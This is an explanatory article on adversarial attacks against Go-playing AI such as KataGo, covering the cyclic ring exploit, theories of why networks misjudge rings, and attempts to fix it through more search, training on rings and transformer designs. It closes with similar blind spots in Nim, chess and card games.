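The cyclic adversary beats KataGo even though it is clearly the weaker Go player. Tony Wang, the paper's lead author and a novice player, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. He beat the earlier passing adversary by more than 250 points in both of their games, according to *Human games*. The cyclic adversary also played over 2,300 games on KGS, a popular online Go server, and finished with a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

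The adversary beats KataGo, which beats essentially every human, yet even a novice can beat the adversary. The adversary may have been at a disadvantage against people because its search still predicted their moves with KataGo's network. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much, since the adversary already does much worse when they switch it to a different KataGo network.

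So it's surprising that the attack works on other programs at all. Wang and colleagues tried the adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without training it on either. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). According to *Transfer*, Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo used 80,000 rollouts, so both were superhuman. The page shows two of the wins over Leela Zero. Judging by the scores, the adversary owned the entire board at the end of both games.

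These percentages are high for a beginner, who should win essentially none of these games. In an online discussion with Wu, Tony Wang pointed out that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would be around the top 250 in the world. The adversary's search was also predicting KataGo's moves and got many of its opponents' moves wrong, so the low win rates don't mean that the other programs judge rings much better. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo (another AlphaZero-style program) on positions with rings, and all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did.

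People can choose their moves more flexibly. Pelrine is a strong amateur, and he learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. He then played without any help from a computer, following roughly four steps:

1. Build a small group and get the program to surround it with a ring.
2. Surround the ring.
3. Make the capture certain before the program defends.
4. Keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

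He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. He also won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on KGS. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, he won only six of nine games.

The attack was harder to set up in the game with nine handicap stones, because the bot's stones surrounded the inner group from the beginning. Pelrine had enclosed the ring by move 141, but the enclosure had many weak points, and the bot could easily have made its stones safe or captured some of his. It did neither, and he captured the ring by move 227. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

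Pelrine was exploiting a whole class of positions, so his wins are better evidence of a general weakness than the adversary's. An attack that depended on one exact sequence of moves, or on some quirk of KataGo's parameters, would be very hard for a person to use against a different program and would probably fail from a starting position with nine extra stones.

### Counting the same liberties again and again

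Wu, KataGo's developer, thinks the networks learn to count a group's liberties with a shortcut that works for almost every shape but fails for large rings.

Counting each liberty exactly once requires some record of which points and stones have already gone into the count. A convolutional layer, which only looks at close neighbours, has no obvious way to keep one. (KataGo also has layers that share averages and maximums over the whole board, but these don't identify which stones belong to which group.)

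An easier method is to pass running totals along the group. If a stone's eastern neighbour has passed it a total of three, and the stone has one liberty of its own, it passes a total of four to the west. In general, the total that stone s passes to its neighbour t is

total(s → t) = own(s) + the sum of total(r → s) over all the other neighbours r in the group,

where own(s) is the number of liberties next to s. Some extra correction is necessary for points that touch two stones, such as G5 in the diagram.

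In a straight chain of 20 stones with five liberties, each next to only one stone, a running total that starts at one end reaches five by the other end and stops there. For any stone in the middle, the total from its left, the total from its right and its own liberties also add up to five. The same method works for groups with branches, as long as no branch connects back to another.

If the two ends of the chain are joined into a ring with the same five liberties, the total never reaches an end. After 20 layers it has gone round once and counted five liberties. After 40 layers it has counted ten, and after 80, roughly the number in a 40-block network, it has counted 20. The same thing happens in the other direction, so the ring looks much safer than it is. A real network wouldn't follow this rule so neatly, but any method that keeps adding without tracking where it has already been can overcount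 in this way.

A network could also count one eye twice in the same way, which would be a worse error. A group with two eyes is alive whatever surrounds it, while a group with many liberties can still die if everything around it is stronger. The network could therefore judge the ring completely safe. KataGo's liberty inputs don't help much, because they don't cover eyes and a ring may already be lost by the time it is down to three liberties.

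Small rings, such as the stones around a single-point eye, shouldn't cause trouble, because a few layers of the network can cover the whole shape and such eyes appear in practically every game. Large rings are rare in ordinary games, so Wu thinks the network would have gained little from learning a more complicated method.

### How good the evidence is

Wu's best evidence comes from editing positions. If he breaks the ring but keeps the inner group surrounded, which is possible because stones can block an escape diagonally without being connected, the misjudgement goes away. The misjudgement doesn't depend on whether the ring's liberties are mostly outside it or shared with the inner group. One participant in the discussion had doubted the theory because KataGo solves other problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu replied that KataGo's success on those problems supports the theory,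 because it fails consistently when there is a large ring.

He is right that this isolates the ring, but it doesn't show that the network is counting anything repeatedly. A network that had learned "rings are safe" as a rule of thumb would react to the edits in the same way. Wu put his confidence in the general explanation above 70% and said he had no direct confirmation.

Wang and colleagues looked inside the network for a more direct answer. They took positions with a complete ring and broke the ring with as small a change as possible, in one case by swapping the colour of a single stone. The change didn't affect the best move, which groups were alive, or how many liberties they had. Yet many KataGo networks evaluated the two boards very differently.

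They then compared the activations, the numbers each layer calculates, on the two boards. At layer 26 of about 40, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly across the entire board, even though the edit had changed only one small area. No earlier layer showed a comparable pattern.

Two further comparisons suggest that these channels are related to rings. In a control pair where the ring was already broken, changing a stone had no unusual effect on them. Wang and colleagues also gave the same ring position to the June 2022 network and to a later one that had trained on cyclic positions, and the same channels differed unusually between the two networks. The training had changed them in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

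The mistake may start before layer 26, since the two networks already differed noticeably by about layer 21. Wang and colleagues say that the channels at layer 26 may only be where the effect is easiest to detect. The study also used just a few positions. Most importantly, it compared activations without changing them. Nobody copied activations from one board to the other, as Haoxing Du's team did for ladders, so we don't know whether altering these channels would make KataGo judge the ring correctly.

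To test Wu's theory directly, researchers would look for a running total that grows as it goes round a ring. The layer 26 result can't replace this test, because a channel that activates for rings could belong to either a faulty count or a rule of thumb. Du said in the same discussion that one group had studied a related question about liberty counting but hadn't got very far. She didn't expect it to be too hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works.

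The part of the theory about convolutional networks looks weaker now. Wu had said he had no idea whether a transformer, a design in which distant points can exchange information directly, would do any better. Tseng and colleagues later trained a Go program with one, and it misjudged rings too. So convolution can't be the only cause, although a transformer might still learn its own version of the faulty count. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. Both explanations could be true, with the shortcut causing the error and self-play failing to correct it.

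## Attempts to remove the cyclic weakness

Developers and researchers have tried giving KataGo more search, which might make up for its misjudgement of rings during a game. They have also tried training it on rings and changing the network's design, which might correct the network itself. Each method made the original cyclic attack win less often, and some stopped it almost completely, but new versions of the attack usually worked.

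### More search

The simplest remedy is to let KataGo search for longer. Against the original adversary, this cut the June 2022 network's losses from 97% of games at 4,096 visits to 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at each of the two higher settings, so both figures could be off by about 12 points. The drop from 82% to 72% may therefore be luck, but the drop from 97% is too large to be explained that way.

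A lower win rate for the adversary doesn't prove that KataGo evaluates rings more accurately. The adversary predicts KataGo's moves without accounting for its search, so the predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also build fewer rings when it searches more, which would give the adversary fewer chances to win even if KataGo evaluated rings no better.

To check this, Wang and colleagues took games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to an older version of the adversary. A Go expert on the team found the last position in each game where KataGo could still have won, and the team measured how much search KataGo needed to choose a winning move. They did this for ten positions, then for six in which the capture was only three moves away.

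| Visits | Winning move chosen (of 10) | Winning move chosen, capture three moves away (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

So KataGo judges these positions better with more search, but it needs a lot of it. In the last of the six, KataGo still chose a losing move at a million visits and found the right one at 2.5 million.

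An adversary can learn to set deeper traps. The final adversary had trained against victims with up to 131,072 visits. When it beat KataGo at ten million visits, the fastest capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. For the older adversary's wins, the average was 6.4. By the simple formula for ladders, looking two moves further takes a hundred times as much search if the network gives each necessary move a probability of 10%.

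Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and had it search each one with a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits is roughly a hundred times what programs use in tournaments, so more search alone won't be a practical fix any time soon.

### Seeding self-play with rings

KataGo's developers began adversarial training in mid-December 2022. Only about 0.08% of self-play games started from positions that already contained a ring of stones under cyclic attack. If one side captured the ring, the result contradicted the network's estimate, and training corrected the estimate for similar positions.

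Wu chose the starting positions by hand from the adversary's games. In a message that Wang and colleagues quote, he says he spent hours adding contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. These examples were probably important, because a network trained only on rings that die might learn that all rings are dead.

The old attack soon stopped working. It had won all 50 of its games against the last 60-block network from before the change, which used 200 visits. Five months later, it won 118 of 2,000 games against the newest 60-block network without search, and none of 400 games when that network used 1,600 visits. This took remarkably little data. KataGo's training run had added about 266 million positions in the meantime, and at a share of 0.08%, only about 210,000 of them would have come from seeded games. (The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent,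 as online players found other rings that KataGo misjudged.)

The retrained adversary won 47% of its games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but it built them along the middle of one side of the board, whereas the original had used a corner. It was also more specialised, winning 56% of its games against the unrepaired network of June 2022, compared with the original's 97%.

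The win rate was rising slowly when Wang and colleagues stopped, and they guessed that reaching 90% might take about 10,000 GPU-days. But later attacks on KataGo took less compute than this suggests.

Tseng and colleagues trained the May 2023 adversary for another 1,098 GPU-days against later networks. It then won 27% of its games against the December 2023 network, even at 65,536 visits. That network had trained about 3.3 times as much with seeded positions as the one from May 2023. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the new attack (and from an unrelated one, the gift attack) to KataGo's training. By May, the new attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%.

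In a separate run, Tseng and colleagues trained the May 2023 adversary further against the May 2024 network. After only 293 GPU-days, it won 56% of its games even when the victim used 65,536 visits. Its rings were larger and more oblong than before. They stopped the training because games against a victim with that much search had begun to take a lot of compute, but the win rate was still rising.

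This attack took about a quarter as much extra training as the previous one, even though its target had been trained on more rings. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the previous adversary had happened to settle on a narrow type of ring that was hard to improve, and that it had spent too long on a series of intermediate networks. They don't think the May 2024 network was easier to exploit. The amount of training an attack needs therefore depends a lot on luck, and there may be an undiscovered attack that needs less.

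People can also copy these newer attacks, though they are harder to copy than the original. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with the attack designed for it. He then tried the larger rings against the same network and won on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu could only add rings that someone had already found. Tseng and colleagues tried to find them before an attacker did, with a procedure called iterated adversarial training. They began with the June 2022 network and the original adversary, and repeated two steps nine times:

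1. Train the victim on a mixture of games, with 18% against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself.
2. Train the adversary against a frozen copy of the new victim until it wins often enough or the compute budget runs out.

In each round, the victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, and it kept its resistance to the earlier ones. The nine rounds of attack took 5,114 GPU-days in total, about 18 times the 282 used for the nine rounds of defence, so most of the compute went into finding attacks to defend against.

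The victim relied on search even against attacks it had trained on. In the last round, it won about 97% of its games against the current adversary at 300 visits but only 74% at 8 visits. The training seems to have improved the network enough for a modest search to find the danger, but not enough for the network to judge these rings reliably without search.

All nine adversaries attacked rings, but in different ways. One built a very large group inside the ring. A few others marked out their own territory first and let the victim invade it, so that the victim itself formed the ring by cutting off the inner group. The last one used a small diamond of stones with a square ring around it. A person would find these attacks about equally difficult, because capturing the weak group inside before the adversary captures the ring works every time. The victim had to relearn much of this response in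 each round.

The final victim had never trained against the ninth adversary. Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries without access to the intermediate victims, which is closer to an outside attacker's position.

| Adversary | Starting point | Further training (GPU-days) | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth round | Eighth-round adversary | 1,005 | 59% |
| "Atari" | Early version of the original adversary, from before it used rings | 1,237 | 4% |
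| "Stall" | The original cyclic adversary | 211 | 5% |

The ninth adversary was the most successful. It still won 42% of its games when the victim used 65,536 visits, although it had never trained against a victim using more than 512.

Of the adversaries that beat Tseng and colleagues' defence, the atari adversary needed the least compute. It leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning that the opponent can capture them on the next move. Its training started from a version that didn't use cyclic attacks, but it developed one anyway. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits, with about 6% of the compute used to train the victim, or less than 5% if the victim's total includes the defenders' work on the earlier adversaries. The stall adversary, which begins by passing for several moves, won 91% at 512 visits.

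Both attacks almost stopped working at 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary won nearly every game against the undefended network at that level. This is the best evidence that iterated training gave real protection. It isn't conclusive, because the original adversary had also made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The atari adversary might have done the same with more training.

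The defence slightly weakened KataGo's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original network won 66% of its games against the final victim. Both are far stronger than any human, so the loss of strength would be acceptable in a program that was actually safe from cyclic attacks.

### Attacks cost more, but new rings still work

Training on rings made KataGo harder to exploit. No published attack on a network trained this way has matched the original attack's 97% win rate at 4,096 visits. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network also built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, which suggests that many of the other shapes that used to work no longer did. Winning reliably now requires more skill, more compute or an existing adversary to build on.

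But the protection doesn't extend to enough new rings. Rings can differ in many ways. They can be large or small, tight or loosely connected, and in the corner or the centre. They can have a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside might be alive, dead or undecided, and the groups around the ring can have any number of liberties. If there were eight features with three options each, there would be 3^8, or 6,561, kinds of ring. An adversary usually finds one or two that work and then has no reason to look for more.

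A person who learns to handle one kind of cyclic attack can handle nearly all of them. If a network had to learn each kind separately, nine rounds of training would cover only a tiny fraction. KataGo seems to be somewhere in between. The version of KataGo produced by the ninth round must have learned something general, because it could resist two unfamiliar attacks when it searched deeply, but a third still beat it.

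An attack trained against one defence can also work against another. The ninth adversary trained only against the victims from iterated training, but it also won 36% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. The two programs had learned from different sets of rings, and neither had learned to counter this adversary's ring reliably.

Since fixing a known attack takes little compute, Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a program fully. This would require finding attacks with much less compute. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which might discover rings without anyone pointing them out, or updating the program while an attacker is still learning to exploit it. These ideas are plausible, but the experiments so far don't show how many attacks would be enough.

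### Replacing convolution with a transformer

Tseng and colleagues trained their vision transformer to test whether the convolutional design caused the misjudgment of rings. This type of network was originally built for images, and theirs divides the board into patches of two by two points.

"Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?" gave a vision transformer the same inputs as KataGo, including the liberty counts and ladder results, but trained it only on its own games because it might have copied KataGo's mistakes if it had learned from KataGo's games. The final network had 16 layers and took 563 GPU-days to train, less than 3% of what KataGo's June 2022 network had needed.

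It was weaker than KataGo, but Tseng and colleagues estimate that it played at the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits and was superhuman with 65,536. A version using 65,536 visits reached ninth place on the KGS server and won two of three games against professionals.

The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against this transformer at 512 visits, about as often as it beat ELF OpenGo. Tseng and colleagues then retrained the adversary against the transformer for 409 GPU-days, and it won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at this level with a cyclic attack, and found this easier than beating the repaired KataGo networks.

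Tseng and colleagues constructed a ring on an 11-by-11 board that the 16-layer transformer also misjudged. Black was winning, yet at 512 visits the program gave White a 79.9% chance. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, White's chance fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the program evaluated the unbroken ring correctly too. If the problem were that 16 layers aren't enough to follow a large ring, the transformer should do much better on a small board. A somewhat deeper transformer probably wouldn't fix this, although a much deeper one might.

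They also trained a small convolutional network in the same way for comparison. As both programs became stronger, they became more vulnerable to cyclic attacks, and the vulnerability showed no sign of falling. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower level of play, so transformers may be slightly more robust at the same strength. These training runs were short, but KataGo's much longer one hadn't removed the weakness before the developers added rings.

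### Rings and ladders in the same network

Ladders and rings both require a program to connect information from distant parts of the board. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, tested whether one change of design would help with both. (None of them is the Wu who develops KataGo.)

They compared two ten-block networks, one fully convolutional and one hybrid in which transformer blocks replaced three of the convolutional blocks. The transformer blocks were spaced so that the hybrid alternated between processing nearby points and processing the whole board. Both networks learned from the same million games by strong human players. The hybrid played better, winning 60.9% of its games against a set of small KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network.

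For ladders, the team collected about 1.7 million examples from human games, half of them ending in escape. They froze each network and trained only a small extra output to predict whether the stones would escape, which measures whether the network has already calculated something useful about the ladder. The convolutional network was right 59% of the time and the hybrid 80%, with uncertain answers counted as wrong.

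The ring test used positions from 24 of the original adversary's published games, with the ring already on the board. Each network played every position 30 times against the adversary. The attack succeeded in 70% of the convolutional network's games and 24% of the hybrid's.

The team also had each network predict who would own the ring's stones at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. Always predicting 0, meaning "undecided", would give an error of 1. So the convolutional network was often confident and wrong. The hybrid was much better, but on average still no more accurate than always predicting 0. It probably judged some rings correctly and others badly.

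In the most direct comparison of the two blind spots, the share of wrong or uncertain ladder predictions fell by half, and successful attacks on rings fell by two-thirds. This doesn't support the idea that design matters only for ladders. Both weaknesses seem to come partly from the difficulty of combining information from different parts of the board.

The ring result is only weak evidence that the hybrid is robust, because Ju and colleagues tested it against the old adversary, which had trained against KataGo, and didn't retrain that adversary against the hybrid. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also did well against the old adversary, but then lost most of its games to a retrained one. No one knows whether the hybrid would do better. The networks were also small, and the improvements on ladders and rings can't be compared directly because the ladder test measured the networks' predictions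 and the ring test measured their play.

Neither network in this experiment learned from self-play, which Tseng and colleagues suspect causes the weakness, yet the convolutional one still misjudged rings badly. Large rings are also rare in human games, so a lack of examples could be enough to produce the error, whether the games come from people or from self-play.

### Newer KataGo networks and the question of size

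KataGo itself has recently adopted transformers. Its developers released the first official version to support them on 29 July 2026 and uploaded the first transformers to the main training run on 25 August, according to KataGo's update log. The run's strongest network is now a transformer. In September the developers reported that these networks were probably still weaker than they should be because of training problems, so further improvements are likely.

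AI Sensei, a service that analyses people's Go games, switched to the new transformers in August 2026 and reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. This suggests an improvement in ordinary games, but those rarely contain large rings. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview, lists circular groups among the remaining difficulties for Go programs.

Nobody seems to have published a test of KataGo's 2026 transformers against cyclic attacks, old or new. Resistance to the old attacks would be weak evidence about the transformer design, because KataGo's training has included games seeded with cyclic positions for years. A fair test would require retraining an adversary against the transformers.

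There is also no experiment that varies network size alone over a wide range. The closest is Wang and colleagues' comparison of three KataGo designs, with 18, 40 and 60 blocks, that learned from the same self-play games. After the developers added seeded positions, all three improved against the original adversary at about the same rate for a given amount of data. The 18-block network has 26 million parameters, the 40-block network has 47 million, and the 60-block network should have roughly 110 million, based on its blocks and channels. So size made little visible difference over a fourfold range, but the comparison used a fixed attack, and the designs differed in more than size.

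The retrained attacks don't show whether larger networks are safer. The 60-block network of May 2023 lost to them less often at 4,096 visits than the smaller 18-block networks that followed, but each network faced a different adversary with a different amount of training. Tseng and colleagues' transformer didn't become safer as it grew from 8 million to 29 million parameters, but its training time also increased.

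KataGo's developers released a larger 28-block network in May 2024. Tseng and colleagues didn't attack it because their software would have needed extra engineering to run it. The developers added a much wider 40-block network in April 2026. To measure the effect of size, researchers could retrain a separate adversary, with the same compute, against each of several networks that differ in size but trained on the same games, and then compare how often the networks lose when given equal search.

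## Other blind spots in Go and in other games

Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that beat KataGo's December 2023 network in a completely different way from the ring attacks. Programs have shown other weaknesses in Go openings and problems, in chess, in card games, and in Nim, which is simple enough to solve with pencil and paper.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues started this adversary from an early version of the original one that did not yet use rings, to encourage exploration. After another 1,697 GPU-days of training, it won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. Its whole training took about 6% as much compute as KataGo's.

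In these games, KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. Take three neighbouring points, a, b and c, and suppose that the surrounding stones leave no other liberties. KataGo is White (O):

```
                 a  b  c
Start            .  O  .
White plays a    O  O  .
Black plays c    .  .  X    captures two stones
White plays b    .  O  .    captures one stone, but the board repeats
```

The last move recreates the starting position, so the rules forbid it. Black's stone on c survives, and a dead black group comes back to life. Even if the move were legal, White would gain nothing, because Black would be to play in the starting position, as if White had passed. A person would not offer the two stones.

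Whether the recapture is legal depends on the exact repetition rule. One common version forbids any repeated board, while another forbids it only if the same player is also to move. The second version allows the recapture, because White moved first in this sequence and Black would move next. KataGo receives the rule as an input, but Wu found that its predictions in these positions don't change when he changes the rule. He thinks the network overgeneralises. Similar shapes appear fairly often in ordinary games, where they are harmless because the moves come in a different order, and the choice between the two rules affects almost no other positions.

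KataGo also has an input that marks moves the repetition rule forbids. But when KataGo offers the stones, the forbidden recapture is still two moves away, so it has to search that far ahead to find that the move is forbidden. That is a short search, and the gift attack weakens faster than the best cyclic attacks as KataGo searches more.

After Wu added gift positions to KataGo's training, the adversary lost all 200 of its test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues didn't retrain the adversary against the repaired network, so we know only that the existing attack stopped working. Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the gift positions too, so the weakness wasn't new. The adversary had done worse against those networks, probably because it had specialised in setting up the trap against one network.

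### Openings, a famous problem and mirror Go

KataGo's developers had used the same kind of repair before anyone discovered the cyclic attack. The program misjudged some variations of the Flying Dagger, a family of complicated corner openings that professionals play, and the developers fixed this by adding variations to its training. Self-play alone rarely corrects such errors, because the network hardly ever plays a move that it wrongly rates as bad.

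A more extreme case is the 120th problem in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. It involves huge groups racing to capture each other, and an early choice can matter 100 moves later. According to Jane Street, earlier programs, including the June 2019 version of KataGo, missed many of the key moves.

Wu then trained KataGo on this one problem for a week with 28 GPUs, or up to 196 GPU-days. That is more than a third of the GPU time KataGo had needed to reach the strength of ELF OpenGo from scratch. About 70% of the self-play games started from positions in the problem. Of these, a sixth began at the initial position and the rest at later positions, taken from human solutions and KataGo's preferred lines. Wu didn't label the moves that people thought were best.

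KataGo rediscovered most of the surprising moves in the human solutions, although it found one of the strangest only in the last few days. It also suggested three new moves. The best known human line had Black winning by three points, but the line KataGo rated highest has White winning by one or two. KataGo still made large errors in some variations and sometimes needed tens of thousands of playouts to find the right move.

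People have spent years on this problem without fully solving it, so it isn't strictly a blind spot. It is still useful evidence, because the same network design and search could handle very unusual fights once the training contained enough of them. But people supplied many of the starting positions. Wu didn't know whether KataGo would have explored enough if every game had begun from the initial position, or whether a less demanding remedy would work for unusual positions in general.

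Mirror Go is a much simpler way to take a program out of familiar positions. White copies each of Black's moves on the opposite side of the centre. If the symmetry lasts, both players finish with roughly equal territory, and White wins because of the extra points it gets for moving second. Black has to break the symmetry, usually by playing the centre point, the only one without a mirror image. For example, Black can steer two matching fights towards the centre and then play there to win the race.

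A program playing itself has little reason to mirror its opponent's moves for a whole game, so it gets little practice against this strategy. KataGo has a setting called antiMirror that adjusts its search when an opponent mirrors it, and Tseng and colleagues switched it on for some of their victims. This is another targeted repair, and it suggests that self-play alone left room for improvement, but it doesn't show how serious the weakness was.

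### Nim and parity

In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from several heaps. A player can take any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. There is a simple rule for perfect play. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, write each number in binary:

```
            fours   twos   ones
3             0      1      1
4             1      0      0
5             1      0      1
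Number of 1s  2      1      2
```

The player to move wants to leave an even number of 1s in every column. Only the twos column is odd here, so the winning move is to take two counters from the heap of three, leaving 1, 4 and 5. The opponent has to change one heap, which makes at least one column odd, and the player can then always make every column even again. An empty board has no 1s, so all its columns are even, and the player who keeps doing this takes the last counter.

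The parity of a string of 0s and 1s is whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s. Parity is trivial to calculate but hard for a neural network to learn from examples, because changing any one digit reverses the answer. Half of a Go board usually gives a good hint about who is ahead, but in Nim, the visible heaps may give no information about the right answer if even one is hidden. Self-play makes learning harder, because the early games are full of mistakes and often give the network the wrong result for a position.

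In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap game started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. The six-heap game added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap game also added a heap of 13.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Search simulations per move | Accuracy of the win estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% |
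| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | Just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | About 50% |

In the five-heap game, a network that always answered "win" would also be right 90% of the time, if every position counts equally. Exactly one position in ten is lost for the player to move, because for any first four heaps, exactly one size of the last heap makes every column even. The policy, which is better evidence than the 90% figure, chose winning moves much more often than chance with five heaps but hardly more often than chance with seven.

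Even the five-heap program had serious gaps. It gave the winning move a probability of 97.9% in the starting position. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, where the only winning move is to take seven from the last heap, it gave taking eight a probability of 97.4%. After more than four million simulations, the search had tried the winning move only about nine times. In a six-heap position where the policy was less confident in its mistakes, 65,536 simulations were enough to find the winning move. In the seven-heap starting position, the policy gave all moves similar probabilities, and four million simulations didn't find any of the three winning moves.

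Zhou and Riis call a program a "champion" if it wins from the normal starting position, perhaps by steering the game towards positions it knows, and an "expert" if it plays well from every legal position. Self-play mostly rewards a program for becoming a champion. This is often enough to win, but an opponent can try to steer the game towards positions the program doesn't know.

The researchers replaced the network with lookup tables in the five-heap game to test whether parity was the cause. The tables had about twice the policy accuracy of the network, but their win estimates were no better. The researchers also tried a version in which each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy in that version is to take one counter at a time, and the program learned this within ten rounds of training.

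Both results fit the parity explanation, but neither is conclusive. The second game is far easier in every respect, so the program might have learned it quickly for reasons unrelated to parity. The lookup tables worked on the smallest board, where the program could visit most positions, and that result can't explain what went wrong with seven heaps.

The experiments also made the game larger while keeping the main part of the network the same size. Zhou and Riis found that adding layers often made training unstable, but they didn't test much larger networks or other designs. So the results show that the program learned less as the board grew, but they don't rule out that scale could fix this. Nim is also only partly a blind spot by the usual definition, because people who don't know the rule for perfect play may play badly too.

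### Chess endgames and the horizon effect

Parity also matters in chess endgames, where players sometimes need to waste a move to make the opponent move at a bad moment. Zhou and Riis tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program in the style of AlphaZero, on a pawn endgame built to imitate a small game of Nim. The policy assigned a probability of 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. But the network estimated the chance of winning at 18% after the losing move and 90% after the winning one, so the search corrected the mistake after a few visits.

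Chess offers an unusually good way to measure such errors. Computers have worked backwards from checkmate to calculate the result of every position with seven or fewer pieces, and these results are stored in endgame tables. Researchers can check a program's moves against the tables in any of these positions, including ones that its own games never reach. Leela Chess Zero can also use the tables while it plays. They give it the right answer directly, as KataGo's ladder inputs do.

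Search doesn't always correct the network's errors. In a game against Stockfish, a more traditional engine, Leela Chess Zero missed a forced checkmate in five moves, and it still couldn't find the mate after examining more than a million positions. The policy had given the first move a probability of 16.5%, so it hadn't dismissed the move. Zhou and Riis note that a traditional engine would usually find such a mate almost instantly. Traditional engines check forcing moves systematically and treat a proven mate as decisive, while Leela's search averages many estimates and spends most of its visits on moves that already look good.

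Older chess engines had a different problem, called the horizon effect. They searched a fixed number of moves ahead and ignored anything beyond that. Suppose an engine searches six turns ahead, counting each player's turn separately, and its trapped bishop will be captured on the fourth. It can offer a pawn that the opponent has to take, which uses two turns and delays the capture to the sixth. Offering a second pawn delays the capture to the eighth turn, which is beyond the search. The engine then counts only the loss of two pawns, which scores better than losing a bishop, worth about three. It gives away both pawns and later loses the bishop anyway.

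Programmers reduced this problem by making engines search past the normal limit while captures or checks were still available. Faster computers and better search methods also let engines look further ahead. A long enough delay can still fool an engine that stops at a finite depth, but such delays are harder to arrange when the engine searches deeper.

### Training an attacker in other games

In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues trained attackers against programs for several games. Like the later adversaries for KataGo, each attacker plays a frozen program and uses the program's own policy to predict its replies. In card games, the attacker also samples the hidden cards according to how likely each hand is given the program's play so far.

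If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the exploitability of a program in a two-player game is

(u₁ + u₂) / 2,

where u₁ and u₂ are the average results of the best possible attacker playing first and second. A trained attacker's results give only a lower bound. Against a replica of AlphaZero that used 800 visits per move, the learned attacker won 65% of games. If it did equally well in both seats, the exploitability was at least 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, or 0.15 on the earlier scale where a loss counts as zero. This is much less than the later attacks on KataGo achieved, but it was already clear that an AlphaZero-style program could be exploitable even when it searched.

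A study of the card game Legends of Code and Magic shows how badly ordinary results can predict this. Each player has a deck of 30 cards and can't see the opponent's hand. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, compared the game's competition champion, ByteRL, which doesn't search, with a new agent that does. The new agent samples possible hands for the opponent, plans a whole turn, and averages the plan's results over the samples. In one test, it won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL, so the two were about equally strong.

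Rubin then trained a separate attacker against each program until the attacker stopped improving. The one trained against ByteRL won 90.1% of its games, but the one trained against a version of the searching agent that used 16 samples won only 61.9%.

The searching agent may have been somewhat stronger than ByteRL when Rubin attacked it, because it knew the opponent's deck list. It scored 50.5% against ByteRL without the list and 59.6% in another test with it. But a modest difference in ordinary strength probably doesn't explain such a large difference under attack.

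More search didn't always help, either. The attacker won 69.3% of the time when the agent used 64 samples and 61.9% when it used 16. This could be luck, since there was only one reported attack on each version. But *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) found a similar effect in simplified poker and another small card game, where a complete strategy's exploitability can be measured. One search method seemed to make the strongest starting strategies slightly more exploitable. The method is guaranteed to be safe only if it runs until its calculations settle, and it didn't have enough time to do so, which let small errors in different parts of the game add up.

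### Poker and leagues of opponents

Most game programs train to win, but some poker programs train to be hard to exploit. The standard method is counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against itself and records its regret for each action, meaning how much better it would have done with that action. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive total regret.

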